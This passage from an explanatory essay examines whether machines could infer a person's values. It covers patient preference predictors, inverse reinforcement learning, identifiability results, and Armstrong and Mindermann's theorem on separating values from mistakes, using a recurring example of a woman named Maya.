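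Earp and colleagues answer that a P4 must be compared with the current alternatives. Relatives rely on old conversations. An *advance directive*, a document in which people say in advance how they want doctors to treat them, may be many years out of date. Rejecting the P4 because preferences change would mean rejecting directives too. A P4 could also use data from the weeks before the patient lost capacity.

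This shows that changing preferences don't favour relatives over machines, but it doesn't settle which preference either should predict. Earp and colleagues aim to predict the preferences the patient held when he was last able to decide for himself. If Maya's father would have come to accept life in a wheelchair after six months, doctors who followed a perfect prediction of his old preference would still be acting against the one he would have formed.

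### Predicting values, and testing the prediction

The philosopher Schwan asks whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits his values. Earp and colleagues favor the second, and want the P4 to disregard irrational fear, weakness of will and passing moods. For example, if a patient had always refused injections because he was terrified of needles, they don't think doctors should withhold an intravenous drug once he is unconscious.

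This is the distinction between predicting what Maya does at eleven o'clock and predicting what she values, and it makes the P4 much harder to test. The tests so far mostly score a prediction against what a person says they would choose. A machine that correctly discounted a patient's fear of needles would be marked wrong whenever the patient answered "no injections". Earp and colleagues recommend comparing predictions with the answers of people who can still speak, including some who are about to lose capacity, and asking those patients again if they recover. They acknowledge that illness may have changed a person who recovers, so what he says then doesn't prove what he wanted before.

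Other objections are mainly practical. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a language model's answer, so Earp and colleagues suggest testing many wordings and combining the results. Social media posts may reflect how someone wanted to appear, but so may what people tell a doctor when planning their care. A family may also find it hard to argue with a confident prediction. The proposed remedies are to make the tool optional, explain its limits, and leave the decision with people.

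Mertes argues that the effort would be better spent on getting people to write advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of such efforts have had limited success, citing a review that found no evidence that planning ahead made care fit patients' goals better. Their critics also suggest having a P4 draft a directive while the person is well and can correct it, which would serve both aims.

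### When the person can speak

Improving on a surrogate is much easier than improving on the person. The medical studies treat the patient's own answer as correct, so the patient would score 100% by definition. If a machine predicted Maya's father's answers better than Maya did, this would show only that it could outperform his daughter, not that it could outperform him. Evidence that surrogates make mistakes therefore doesn't support Premise 3, that a machine could track what would satisfy Maya better than she does.

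A competent person's decision also has an authority that no prediction has. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that writing an advance directive is a way of choosing, as well as evidence of what someone would choose. Similarly, when Maya signs a contract for the new job, her signature commits her in a way that even an accurate forecast that she would sign does not.

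A simple rule matched close relatives at predicting patients' wishes, and that finding probably does carry over. It fits the evidence from speed dates and digital twins that much of a prediction's accuracy can come from general knowledge about people.

Developers are adapting the P4 for people who can take part in their own decisions. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that learns a person's priorities, such as comfort, independence and not burdening others, by asking about concrete scenarios. It is meant to help people who know what matters to them but struggle to combine it with complicated medical information. Maya could use something similar for her job decision, and unlike her father, she could correct it when it got her priorities wrong.

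## Inferring a value function from behaviour

A machine could infer Maya's priorities from what she does instead of asking her, because people are often wrong about why they make their choices. Premise 4 is that the available data are enough for a machine to learn what would satisfy her, and behaviour is probably the most plentiful data about her.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer people's goals from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers give a system a rule for scoring its results, and it learns by trial and error to score highly. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but it is unclear what rule would teach a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and works back to a scoring rule that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement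 learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem. Economists had independently developed similar methods for estimating preferences from sequences of choices (Rawat and Rust, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### Setting up the problem

To apply the method to Maya's evenings, a researcher would specify:

- the *states* she can be in, such as rested or tired at eleven o'clock;
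- the *actions* open to her, which are watching videos and going to bed;
- the chance that each action leads to each next state, such as the chance that a late night leaves her tired;
- a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, for how much a reward tomorrow counts compared with the same reward tonight.

Maya's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Her *reward function* assigns a number to each step and formally represents her values. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow. The machine observes the policy, or a sample of it, and tries to recover the reward function.

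It also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. The simplest is that Maya always takes the best action, but since she watches videos on some evenings and sleeps on others, this would mean the two are exactly equal in value.

Researchers therefore often assume *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

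exp(β × value).

The number β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the best option.

### Maya's 73 evenings

With two options, noisy rationality implies that the ratio of Maya's video evenings to her sleep evenings is exp(β × d), where d is how much more she values video than sleep. She watched videos on 73 evenings and slept on 27, so

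d = ln(73/27) / β.

If β is 1, then d is about 1, and the machine concludes that video is worth 1 unit more to her than sleep. With a hundred evenings of data, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.6 to 1.4, so every value in it implies that she values video more than sleep.

The machine can also combine what it knew beforehand with the actions it observes to get a probability for each candidate reward function, as Ramachandran and Amir showed. Suppose it considers only two candidates, one in which video is worth 1 unit more than sleep and one in which the reverse is true. Maya says she would rather sleep, so the machine starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of sleep. If she prefers video, she should watch on 73% of evenings, and if she prefers sleep, on 27%. Each evening of video therefore multiplies the odds in favour of video by 73/27, or about 2.7, and each evening of sleep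 divides them by the same amount. Once video is five evenings ahead, those odds have risen by a factor of more than 140, enough to outweigh what she said. After 73 evenings of video and 27 of sleep, they have risen by a factor of nearly 10²⁰.

The machine becomes this confident because its model allows Maya to make random mistakes but not the same mistake most nights. If the model allowed for systematic mistakes, the machine could again conclude that she might prefer sleep.

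The randomness in the model can represent either mistakes or reasons the machine can't see. Rawat and Rust explain that economists get the same formula by assuming that people always choose the best option but that the observer can't see all their reasons. Maya might have a headache one evening, or a friend might have recommended a series. If these hidden reasons follow a particular probability distribution, her choices will look random to the machine exactly as noisy rationality predicts. The two interpretations lead to different advice, because if the randomness consists of mistakes, Maya should have watched videos on all 100 evenings, whereas if it consists of hidden reasons, she was right every time, including the 27 evenings when she went to bed.

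### Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

*Identifiability* is the question of whether any amount of data could single out one answer. Ng and Russell pointed out that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward function that gives zero to everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever Maya does. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a definite answer, but there is no particular reason to think Maya's real values are the ones with the widest margin.

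Noisy rationality rules out the all-zero reward, because someone with no preference would watch videos on about 50 evenings out of 100, not 73. But the scale and zero point of the rewards remain ambiguous. The predictions depend only on β multiplied by the difference in reward, so video could be worth one unit more than sleep with a β of 1, or half a unit more with a β of 2. Adding 5 units to every reward also leaves the predictions unchanged.

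Neither of these affects which option ranks highest. The scale could still cause errors if Maya chooses more consistently in some situations than in others. Suppose the machine assumes that β is 1 everywhere, but she is five times as consistent when choosing between jobs as she is at eleven o'clock at night. It would then overestimate how much the jobs matter to her, compared with her evenings, by a factor of five.

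Rewards can also move between one evening and the next. Here are two reward functions for Maya, with a discount factor of 0.9:

| | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Watching videos tonight | 1 | 2.8 |
| Being tired the next evening | 0 | −2 |
| Total value of staying up | 1 | 2.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 1 |

According to R₁, Maya mildly enjoys the videos and doesn't mind being tired. According to R₂, she enjoys them a lot and pays for it the next day. Both predict that she will watch on 73% of evenings. Computer scientists call this change *potential shaping*. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

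R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In this example, Φ is 2 when Maya is tired and 0 when she is rested. She receives an extra 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for entering the tired state and loses 2 when she leaves it an evening later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss is also worth 1.8, so it cancels the gain.

Rewards can also shift between the possible results of a single action. Suppose the app picks Maya's first video at random, half the time a comedy and half the time the news. She might value the comedy at 2 and the news at 0, or the reverse. Either way, opening the app is worth 1 on average, so her decision to open it doesn't show which she prefers. Her skips would show it if she could skip videos, but then the machine would have another decision to observe.

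### Which ambiguities are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the Oxford computer scientists Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out when such differences matter. They proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if one can be turned into the other by multiplying all rewards by a positive number, by potential shaping, by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward, or by a combination of these.

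Under noisy rationality with a known β, two reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour only if they differ by the last two kinds of change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a machine with the right behavioural model will learn a reward function that ranks every policy correctly. To do this, it would need to know Maya's whole policy, not just 100 evenings of it. Skalse and Abate also note that a wrong β doesn't harm the ranking, as long as the rest of the model is right.

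This result strongly supports Premise 4. Behaviour can't show whether R₁ or R₂ is right, but that doesn't matter if the machine is only meant to work out how Maya should spend her evenings as things are now. The result doesn't hold if we assume she always acts optimally, because two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently.

However, the ranking may not hold in a new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that the ambiguity is harmless if the machine uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it, but that this is not guaranteed elsewhere. Suppose that in the new city Maya would have to start work so early that a late night would leave her tired for two evenings instead of one. Staying up would still be worth 1 under R₁, but under R₂ it would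 be worth 2.8 − 0.9 × 2 − 0.9² × 2 = −0.62, so going to bed would be better.

This is awkward because the main reason to infer someone's values, instead of copying their behaviour, is to find out what would be good in new circumstances. Economists face the same problem. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been very high for so long that past data gave little basis for predicting the effect of lowering them. The researchers estimated what people wanted from their cars and used these estimates to simulate the effects of other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could make most Danes better off while increasing revenue and reducing carbon emissions. Such predictions depend on the estimated preferences being right in conditions nobody has observed.

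The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of extrapolates much less from its data. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved overall route quality by 16% to 24%. This shows that the method can work on a very large scale when people make similar choices repeatedly. But the study combined many travellers' trips, so it is weaker evidence that a machine could learn one person's values. It is also weaker evidence that the method would work for choices people rarely make, such as moving house.

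Data from more than one environment can reduce the ambiguity. On holiday, Maya can sleep late and isn't tired afterwards. R₁ predicts that she would still watch videos on 73% of those evenings, while R₂ predicts 94%. The machine could therefore learn more from watching her for a few weeks of holiday than from another ten years of ordinary evenings. This works only if her holidays change the consequences of staying up but not what she wants from an evening.

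### How far a wrong model can mislead

All of this assumes the machine has the right model of the person's behaviour, which it won't have. People overestimate their control over events, undervalue the future and change their minds. A method based on the wrong model still gives a definite answer, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this answer need not be the person's real reward function. The important question is whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred values.

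In *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both put all policies in the same order. They prove that if the machine is even slightly wrong about the discount factor, or about how likely each action is to lead to each result, it has no guarantee of keeping the error in the reward function it infers below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

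An extreme version of Maya's rewards shows how this could happen. Suppose watching videos has a reward of 901 for her and being tired the next evening has a reward of −1,000. With a discount factor of 0.90, staying up is worth 901 − 900 = 1, so she watches on 73% of evenings. With a discount factor of 0.91, it would be worth 901 − 910 = −9, and she would almost never do it. A machine that wrongly assumes 0.91 will reject her true reward function as incompatible with her behaviour. It might select R₁ instead and infer that she doesn't mind being tired at all.

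But this example needs two enormous quantities that almost cancel out. With the more ordinary numbers in R₂, changing the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.91 only lowers the value of staying up from 1 to 0.98. Skalse and Abate's theorems show that the machine can't guarantee a good answer if every reward function is possible, but not that large errors are common. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't among them.

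They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to the largest possible error in the reward function. If Maya values video 0.001 units more than sleep and β is 1, she will watch on 50.025% of evenings. If she values sleep 0.001 units more, she will watch on 49.975%. The two policies are almost identical but the preferences are opposite, and no one could realistically observe enough evenings to tell them apart. Confusing them hardly matters in this case, because she is so close to indifferent. But if β is 0.001, the same percentages mean that one option is worth a whole unit more to her than the other and that she is very bad at choosing it. The machine therefore can't treat a nearly even split as a sign that little is at stake without a measure of how noisy her choices are.

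### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they began with a worst case. They considered people choosing from a continuous range of actions and proved that, for any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the machine's model but whose reward function is far from the one the machine infers.

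In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden setting determines whether low or high numbers are more rewarding. The person picks 1, and the machine infers that high numbers are more rewarding. Low numbers actually are, but the person wildly overvalues an extremely narrow band of numbers around 1. The band is so narrow that overvaluing it makes almost no difference to the person's behaviour overall, but it contains the choice the machine observed. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

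Their reassuring result covers people whose behaviour changes more smoothly with their rewards. Write θ for the numbers that specify the true reward function, θ̂ for the machine's estimate, and D for the average difference between the person's behaviour and the machine's model of it (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions). Then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

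where c is a positive number that depends on how sharply behaviour responds to rewards. If better psychology reduced D to a quarter of its previous size, the upper limit on the typical error would fall by half.

This result relies on a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, it means that as the reward for something rises, an option that has become less attractive doesn't become more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that the condition can fail even in a simple navigation task, where moving up was best when a reward setting was low or high, but not in between.

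In some of their experiments, simulated people crossed a small grid towards a goal, with lava along the way and a safer stopping point that was worth less. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others were too impatient to make the longer journey. The machine's model included neither bias. Its errors about the value of the goal grew with the bias, but small differences in behaviour never led to large errors.

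Another experiment used a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the machine had to infer from their steering where the pad was. The ten players tended to crash early because they didn't allow enough for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them, treated it as the true human policy, and gave the machine a series of models of the player, ranging from a nearly perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the machine located the pad.

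This is encouraging, but the researchers had placed the pad themselves, so they could see how people fly when trying to land in a known spot. Nobody can give Maya a known preference for sleep and then watch how she acts on it.

Skalse and Abate make three other objections. The result assumes that the data determine a single reward function, which is usually false. It also depends on log-concavity, and nobody has established when that holds for real people. Finally, the distance between θ̂ and θ is a poor measure of error, because multiplying a reward function by 1,000 puts it far from the original without changing any ranking, while a reward function with tiny values is very close to its negative, which reverses every ranking. Hong and colleagues accept the first two as limitations, and warn that anyone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong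 answer without knowing it.

The two teams' results are compatible. A machine that improves its model of Maya will probably improve its estimate of her values too, but it can't determine from her behaviour alone how large the remaining error is. That uncertainty matters less for a machine that suggests a bedtime than for one that acts on its estimate without asking her.

The model can also be wrong because people's behaviour changes as they learn what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes assume that their policy stays the same over time. Maya's first months in a new city would break that assumption, because she would still be finding out which neighbourhoods and friends she liked. People also act on beliefs the machine can't see. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an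 agent's behaviour can reveal about its beliefs, and therefore how well it can be used to predict what the agent would do when conditions change.

### Outcomes that people never act on

Even a perfect model of a person's behaviour would miss some of their values, because people care about many things that they never get to act on. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to run away from one. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the *value generalization problem*. A machine could learn every value that a person's behaviour reveals and still have no information about the rest. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable, because a machine that can bring about more outcomes needs to predict how people would value them.

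Statistics about other people can fill part of the gap, just as Spotify can predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard. De Font-Reaulx thinks this won't be enough for highly personal situations, where other people may not be a good guide, or for new technologies and disasters, where there are no earlier cases.

Maya's values are even harder to infer for some outcomes than for scorpions. If her father lies convincingly about how he is managing, she will behave exactly as she would if he were telling the truth, even though the difference matters to her.

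De Font-Reaulx's solution is to infer values from other values. He is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy. If someone gets vaccinated against flu, a machine can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu. A machine using standard inverse reinforcement learning might instead infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and could keep booking her vaccinations after flu had died out.

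He proposes that the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about. Suppose Maya has never thought about whether her father should have a stairlift, but a bad fall would count as −100 for her. She believes that a stairlift would reduce the chance of one from 30% to 10%. If nothing else about it matters to her, its value is

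(0.1 × −100) − (0.3 × −100) = 20.

The machine could work this out without ever seeing her choose a stairlift, if it sees that she phones her aunt to check on her father. She would have little reason to call if she cared only about believing that he was safe, so the calls are evidence that she cares whether he really is.

This is a promising way to infer more than behaviour shows directly, and it resembles how people guess each other's wishes. But the machine would have to account for Maya's beliefs as well as her basic values, since the 30% and the 10% are her own estimates. It would also have to detect if she cared about the stairlift for some other reason, such as the embarrassment it would cause her father.

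Scorpions and disasters are also unusually easy cases. They threaten almost everything people care about, so a rough idea of someone's values is enough to predict that the person would rather avoid them. But moving would give Maya better work and make it harder to see her father, so the machine would need to know how much each matters to her relative to the other. If she has never had to choose between them, her past behaviour may contain very little evidence about this.

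## Telling values apart from mistakes

Suppose the machine had unlimited computing power and a table of what Maya would do in every possible situation, including a forced choice between better work and living near her father. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asks how anyone could use such a table to work out even roughly what a person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem because no real machine will have such complete data, but he thinks it is still wide open.

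### Why better prediction isn't enough

With a perfect table, the machine could imitate Maya exactly, taking the jobs she would take and staying up on the evenings when she would stay up. To choose better than she does, it also needs information about which of her choices are mistakes. Christiano points out that more accurate predictions, the usual way to improve a model, can't separate the good part of a person's decisions from the bad part. Any improvement on her choices has to come from the model of her errors, which he therefore calls "the main affair".

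Christiano accepts that crude models of human error work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally, but he doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a tangle of processes shaped by evolution, and describing how they depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals may be as hard as describing human behaviour completely. If someone did find a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he expects it would be something like reproductive success, which is not what Maya means by her values.

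### A second reading of Maya's evenings

The machine in the last section assumed noisy rationality and concluded that video is worth 1 unit more to Maya than sleep. But suppose instead that video brings her 4 units tonight and costs her 6 tomorrow, and that at eleven o'clock she gives tomorrow only half the weight it deserves. Then

how good staying up seems to her: 4 − ½ × 6 = +1

how good it is by her own values: 4 − 6 = −2.

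She acts on the +1, so she watches on 73 evenings out of 100, just as before. On the first reading, a machine that locked the app at eleven would usually take away something she values, while on the second, she would be 2 units better off every time it stopped her from watching. The machine could not work out which reading is right by observing ordinary evenings, however many it observed.

Observing her on holiday, when late nights don't leave her tired, wouldn't settle the question either. On the second reading, she would then watch video on 98% of evenings, but the same is true on a third reading, in which video brings 4 units, tiredness takes away only 3, and she gives the tiredness full weight. On that third reading, staying up is worth +1 to her even when it leaves her tired.

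Decisions made in advance look more promising. At noon, both the videos and the tiredness are in the future. If Maya undervalues everything that isn't happening now, she will discount both equally, compare 4 with 6, and set a timer to lock the app. On the third reading, she would have no reason to. If she does set it, the machine can infer that she judges the evening differently at noon and at eleven, but not which judgement is the mistake. She may forget at eleven how bad the morning will be, or forget at noon how much she will need to unwind.

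### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty is completely general. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the *planner*, the process (biases included) that turns a reward function into behaviour. A pair fits Maya if p(R) = π, where π is her policy. The machine is given π exactly and has to find the right pair. The theorem covers policies without randomness, so the description of each state has to include whatever makes Maya watch on one evening and sleep on another.

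For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Maya's behaviour is therefore equally consistent with her loving being exhausted and with her caring only about something unrelated to what she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann focus on three degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour without explaining it, and on a fourth pair that reverses a sensible explanation.

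| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and produces π | 0 for everything | She values nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is right |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is wrong |
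| A sensible planner, reversed | Her real values with the signs reversed | She wants what she actually hates, and is very bad at getting it |

The reversed pair (−p, −R) gives the same policy as (p, R) because the two minus signs cancel. If the planner −p treats any reward function as p would treat the negative of that function, then −p treats −R as p would treat R.

Observing Maya in more environments can remove some of the ordinary ambiguity about rewards, but it doesn't help tell these pairs apart, because each one fits what she would do in every environment.

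### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

These explanations look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler theories to contrived ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that the razor fails.

For any pair that fits Maya, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy in one easy step. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three degenerate pairs come close to this minimum, since each consists of the policy plus a line or two of code. If the shortest program for Maya's policy were 1,000,000 bits long, a degenerate pair might need 1,000,100.

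Even if a few values and biases can summarise an enormous amount of behaviour, the degenerate pairs can use the same summary. If her values and biases give the shortest description of her policy, a degenerate pair can store the policy in that form and add the line or two it needs. The sensible explanation can therefore be only slightly shorter than a degenerate pair, and it is hardly any shorter than its own reversal.

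In the 2018 conference version of the paper, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the sensible explanation is probably much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every mistake. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people's values would have to state how much each irrelevant number changed each price. If such details brought the sensible pair to 1,010,000 bits, a machine that halved an explanation's probability for every extra bit would give the degenerate pair a probability 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times higher. Mindermann and Armstrong call this part of their argument a conjecture, because nobody has written the sensible explanation in full and so its length can't be measured.

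The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stood for the correct explanation of Maya, which would make that explanation the simplest. But the inventor would have to know the correct explanation already.

### What the theorem leaves open

*Regret* is the difference between the best result available and the result someone gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible. If video and sleep are each worth between −1 and 1 to Maya on a given evening, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the machine imposes an option worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If the machine knows nothing about her values, it can do no better than toss a coin, which limits its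 expected regret to 1.

This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that a machine would do so badly with a typical person. It also assumes that the machine starts with no idea how people turn values into behaviour. The theorem doesn't show that Maya has no values or that they are unknowable, because people work out each other's values every day and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake and can't come from observation alone.

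They compare their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little loose, because what Maya values is presumably a fact about her. But the result means that premise 4, that the available data are enough, is false if the data consist only of behaviour. The premise could still be true if someone also gives the machine suitable assumptions, and there are several proposals for what these might be.

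### Building in known biases

One option is to tell the machine which mistakes people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person multiplies the value of something d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, tomorrow counts half as much as today, as in the second reading of Maya's evenings. Such a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

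Their program analysed the routes of simulated people walking through a small town to find somewhere to eat. One set off for a vegetarian café but went into a doughnut shop on the way. Another took a longer route to the café that avoided the shop. Each restaurant had an immediate value and a delayed one, so a doughnut could be tempting now and disappointing later. The program calculated how probable each of many combinations of values, beliefs and biases was, given the route.

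In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A program that did not allow for the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts. The program that allowed for it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because the one long detour looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who judged the same three walks, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

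This shows that a machine can infer, for a reason people can understand, that someone values the opposite of what they usually choose. The evidence that this inference is right is weak. The 54% had a margin of error of 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. More importantly, the study measured accuracy against human opinion, so the result could show only that the machine shared people's normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

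The method also needs the right list of biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline despite several late nights. A machine that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing at night, and delete the paper so that she can enjoy writing it again.

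If the machine correctly identifies a person's bias, the bias can even help it learn what they value. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would move away from a dangerous hole whichever reward was larger, so their choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals which one it is.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) has a similarly hopeful result for people making separate yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Suppose Maya drives to her father's flat whenever she thinks there is at least a 10% chance that he has fallen. This means she treats a missed fall as nine times as bad as a wasted journey. The paper shows that in this restricted setting a machine can identify such trade-offs exactly, even for some people who don't decide optimally. By Armstrong and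 Mindermann's theorem, the machine must still assume something about how people go wrong. If Maya sets off when the real chance is 10% but her anxiety makes it feel like 30%, she actually considers a missed fall only about 2.3 times as bad as a wasted journey, but her journeys look exactly the same.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn people's biases instead of relying on a list of them. To get around the theorem, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The reversed pair fits this assumption too, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the person's goals are already known for some of the tasks.

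The "people" were programs moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, some were short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious, and some gave in to temptation. The machine trained a neural network to imitate how the programs planned, then inferred the rewards. Shah and colleagues scored it by the percentage of the maximum real reward that someone would collect by acting on its inferences.

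| What the machine assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour is optimal | 67% |
| Behaviour is noisily rational | 80% |
| The planner is unknown but close to optimal | 86% |
| The planner is unknown, but some rewards are known | 90% |
| The planner is unknown, with no further assumption | 3% |

The last row shows what the theorem means in practice. The machine with no normative assumption learned almost nothing about what the simulated people wanted, but it was the best at predicting what they would do. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72% of moves in new grids, while no other version predicted more than 64%. Someone choosing between these machines by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that was useless for giving advice.

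The successful versions used a neural network to approximate planning, which lowered their scores. On a perfect planner, they scored about 87%, compared with 98% when an exact model of that planner replaced the network. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the time being, the loss from using an approximate planner outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Better networks may have reduced that loss since 2019.

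The assumptions seem harder to meet for Maya. In some tasks, such as catching a train, her goal is fairly obvious, and a machine could learn from them that she always underestimates how long it takes to pack. But Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The machine may learn little from her packing about how she weighs a video against a night's sleep.

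### Impulsive and reflective selves

Another approach is to divide the person in two. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model someone scrolling through videos as an impulsive self, which reacts to each item, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. After each video, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the video is so "moreish" that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Let v be the average value of a video she wants and W the value of spending that time on something else. Then, if she opens the app,

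average number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the videos Maya wants, and the second covers those she watches because she can't stop. Suppose v is 6 and W is 1. If q is 8/9 and p is 1/2, she watches ten videos on average, of which she wants nine, and the session is worth 5 × 9 − 1 = 44. If we swap the two probabilities, she still watches ten on average but wants only two, and the session is worth 5 × 2 − 8 = 2. The swap doesn't change the whole distribution of session lengths, so nobody could distinguish the two cases from records of how long she watches.

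The machine can learn more from the user's behaviour outside the session. In this model, her reflective self decides whether to open the app. If the videos become steadily more moreish, her sessions get longer until she abruptly quits. A machine that assumed long sessions meant happy users could not explain why she quit.

But Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume in their model that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. This is plausible when the impulse is to watch videos late at night. It is much less plausible for someone whose reflective self has absorbed the idea that rest is laziness, and who sees her friends only on impulse. A machine that always followed her reflective preferences would help her work through every weekend.

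### What she says and what her brain does

Asking Maya doesn't settle which reading is right by itself, because her answer is part of the table of her behaviour and the theorem applies to it too. She says that she would rather sleep, which most people would take as good evidence for the second reading, but she might say it because it sounds responsible. To use her words, the machine needs an assumption such as "what people say calmly and sincerely about their priorities is usually true". That seems a good assumption, but people's explanations of their own choices are too unreliable for it to apply to everything they say.

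Brain data might help because they show how a person reaches a decision as well as what she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, and he has been betting as though he does. She matches his bet, so the cards will decide who wins. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to enjoy a big win, and have guessed from his confidence that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it bet when those chances were high or low.

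This works only if the parts of the program are labelled correctly, and the parts of a brain have no such labels. A scan might show a burst of activity whenever Maya opens the app, but researchers would have to decide whether to call it enjoyment, craving or relief.

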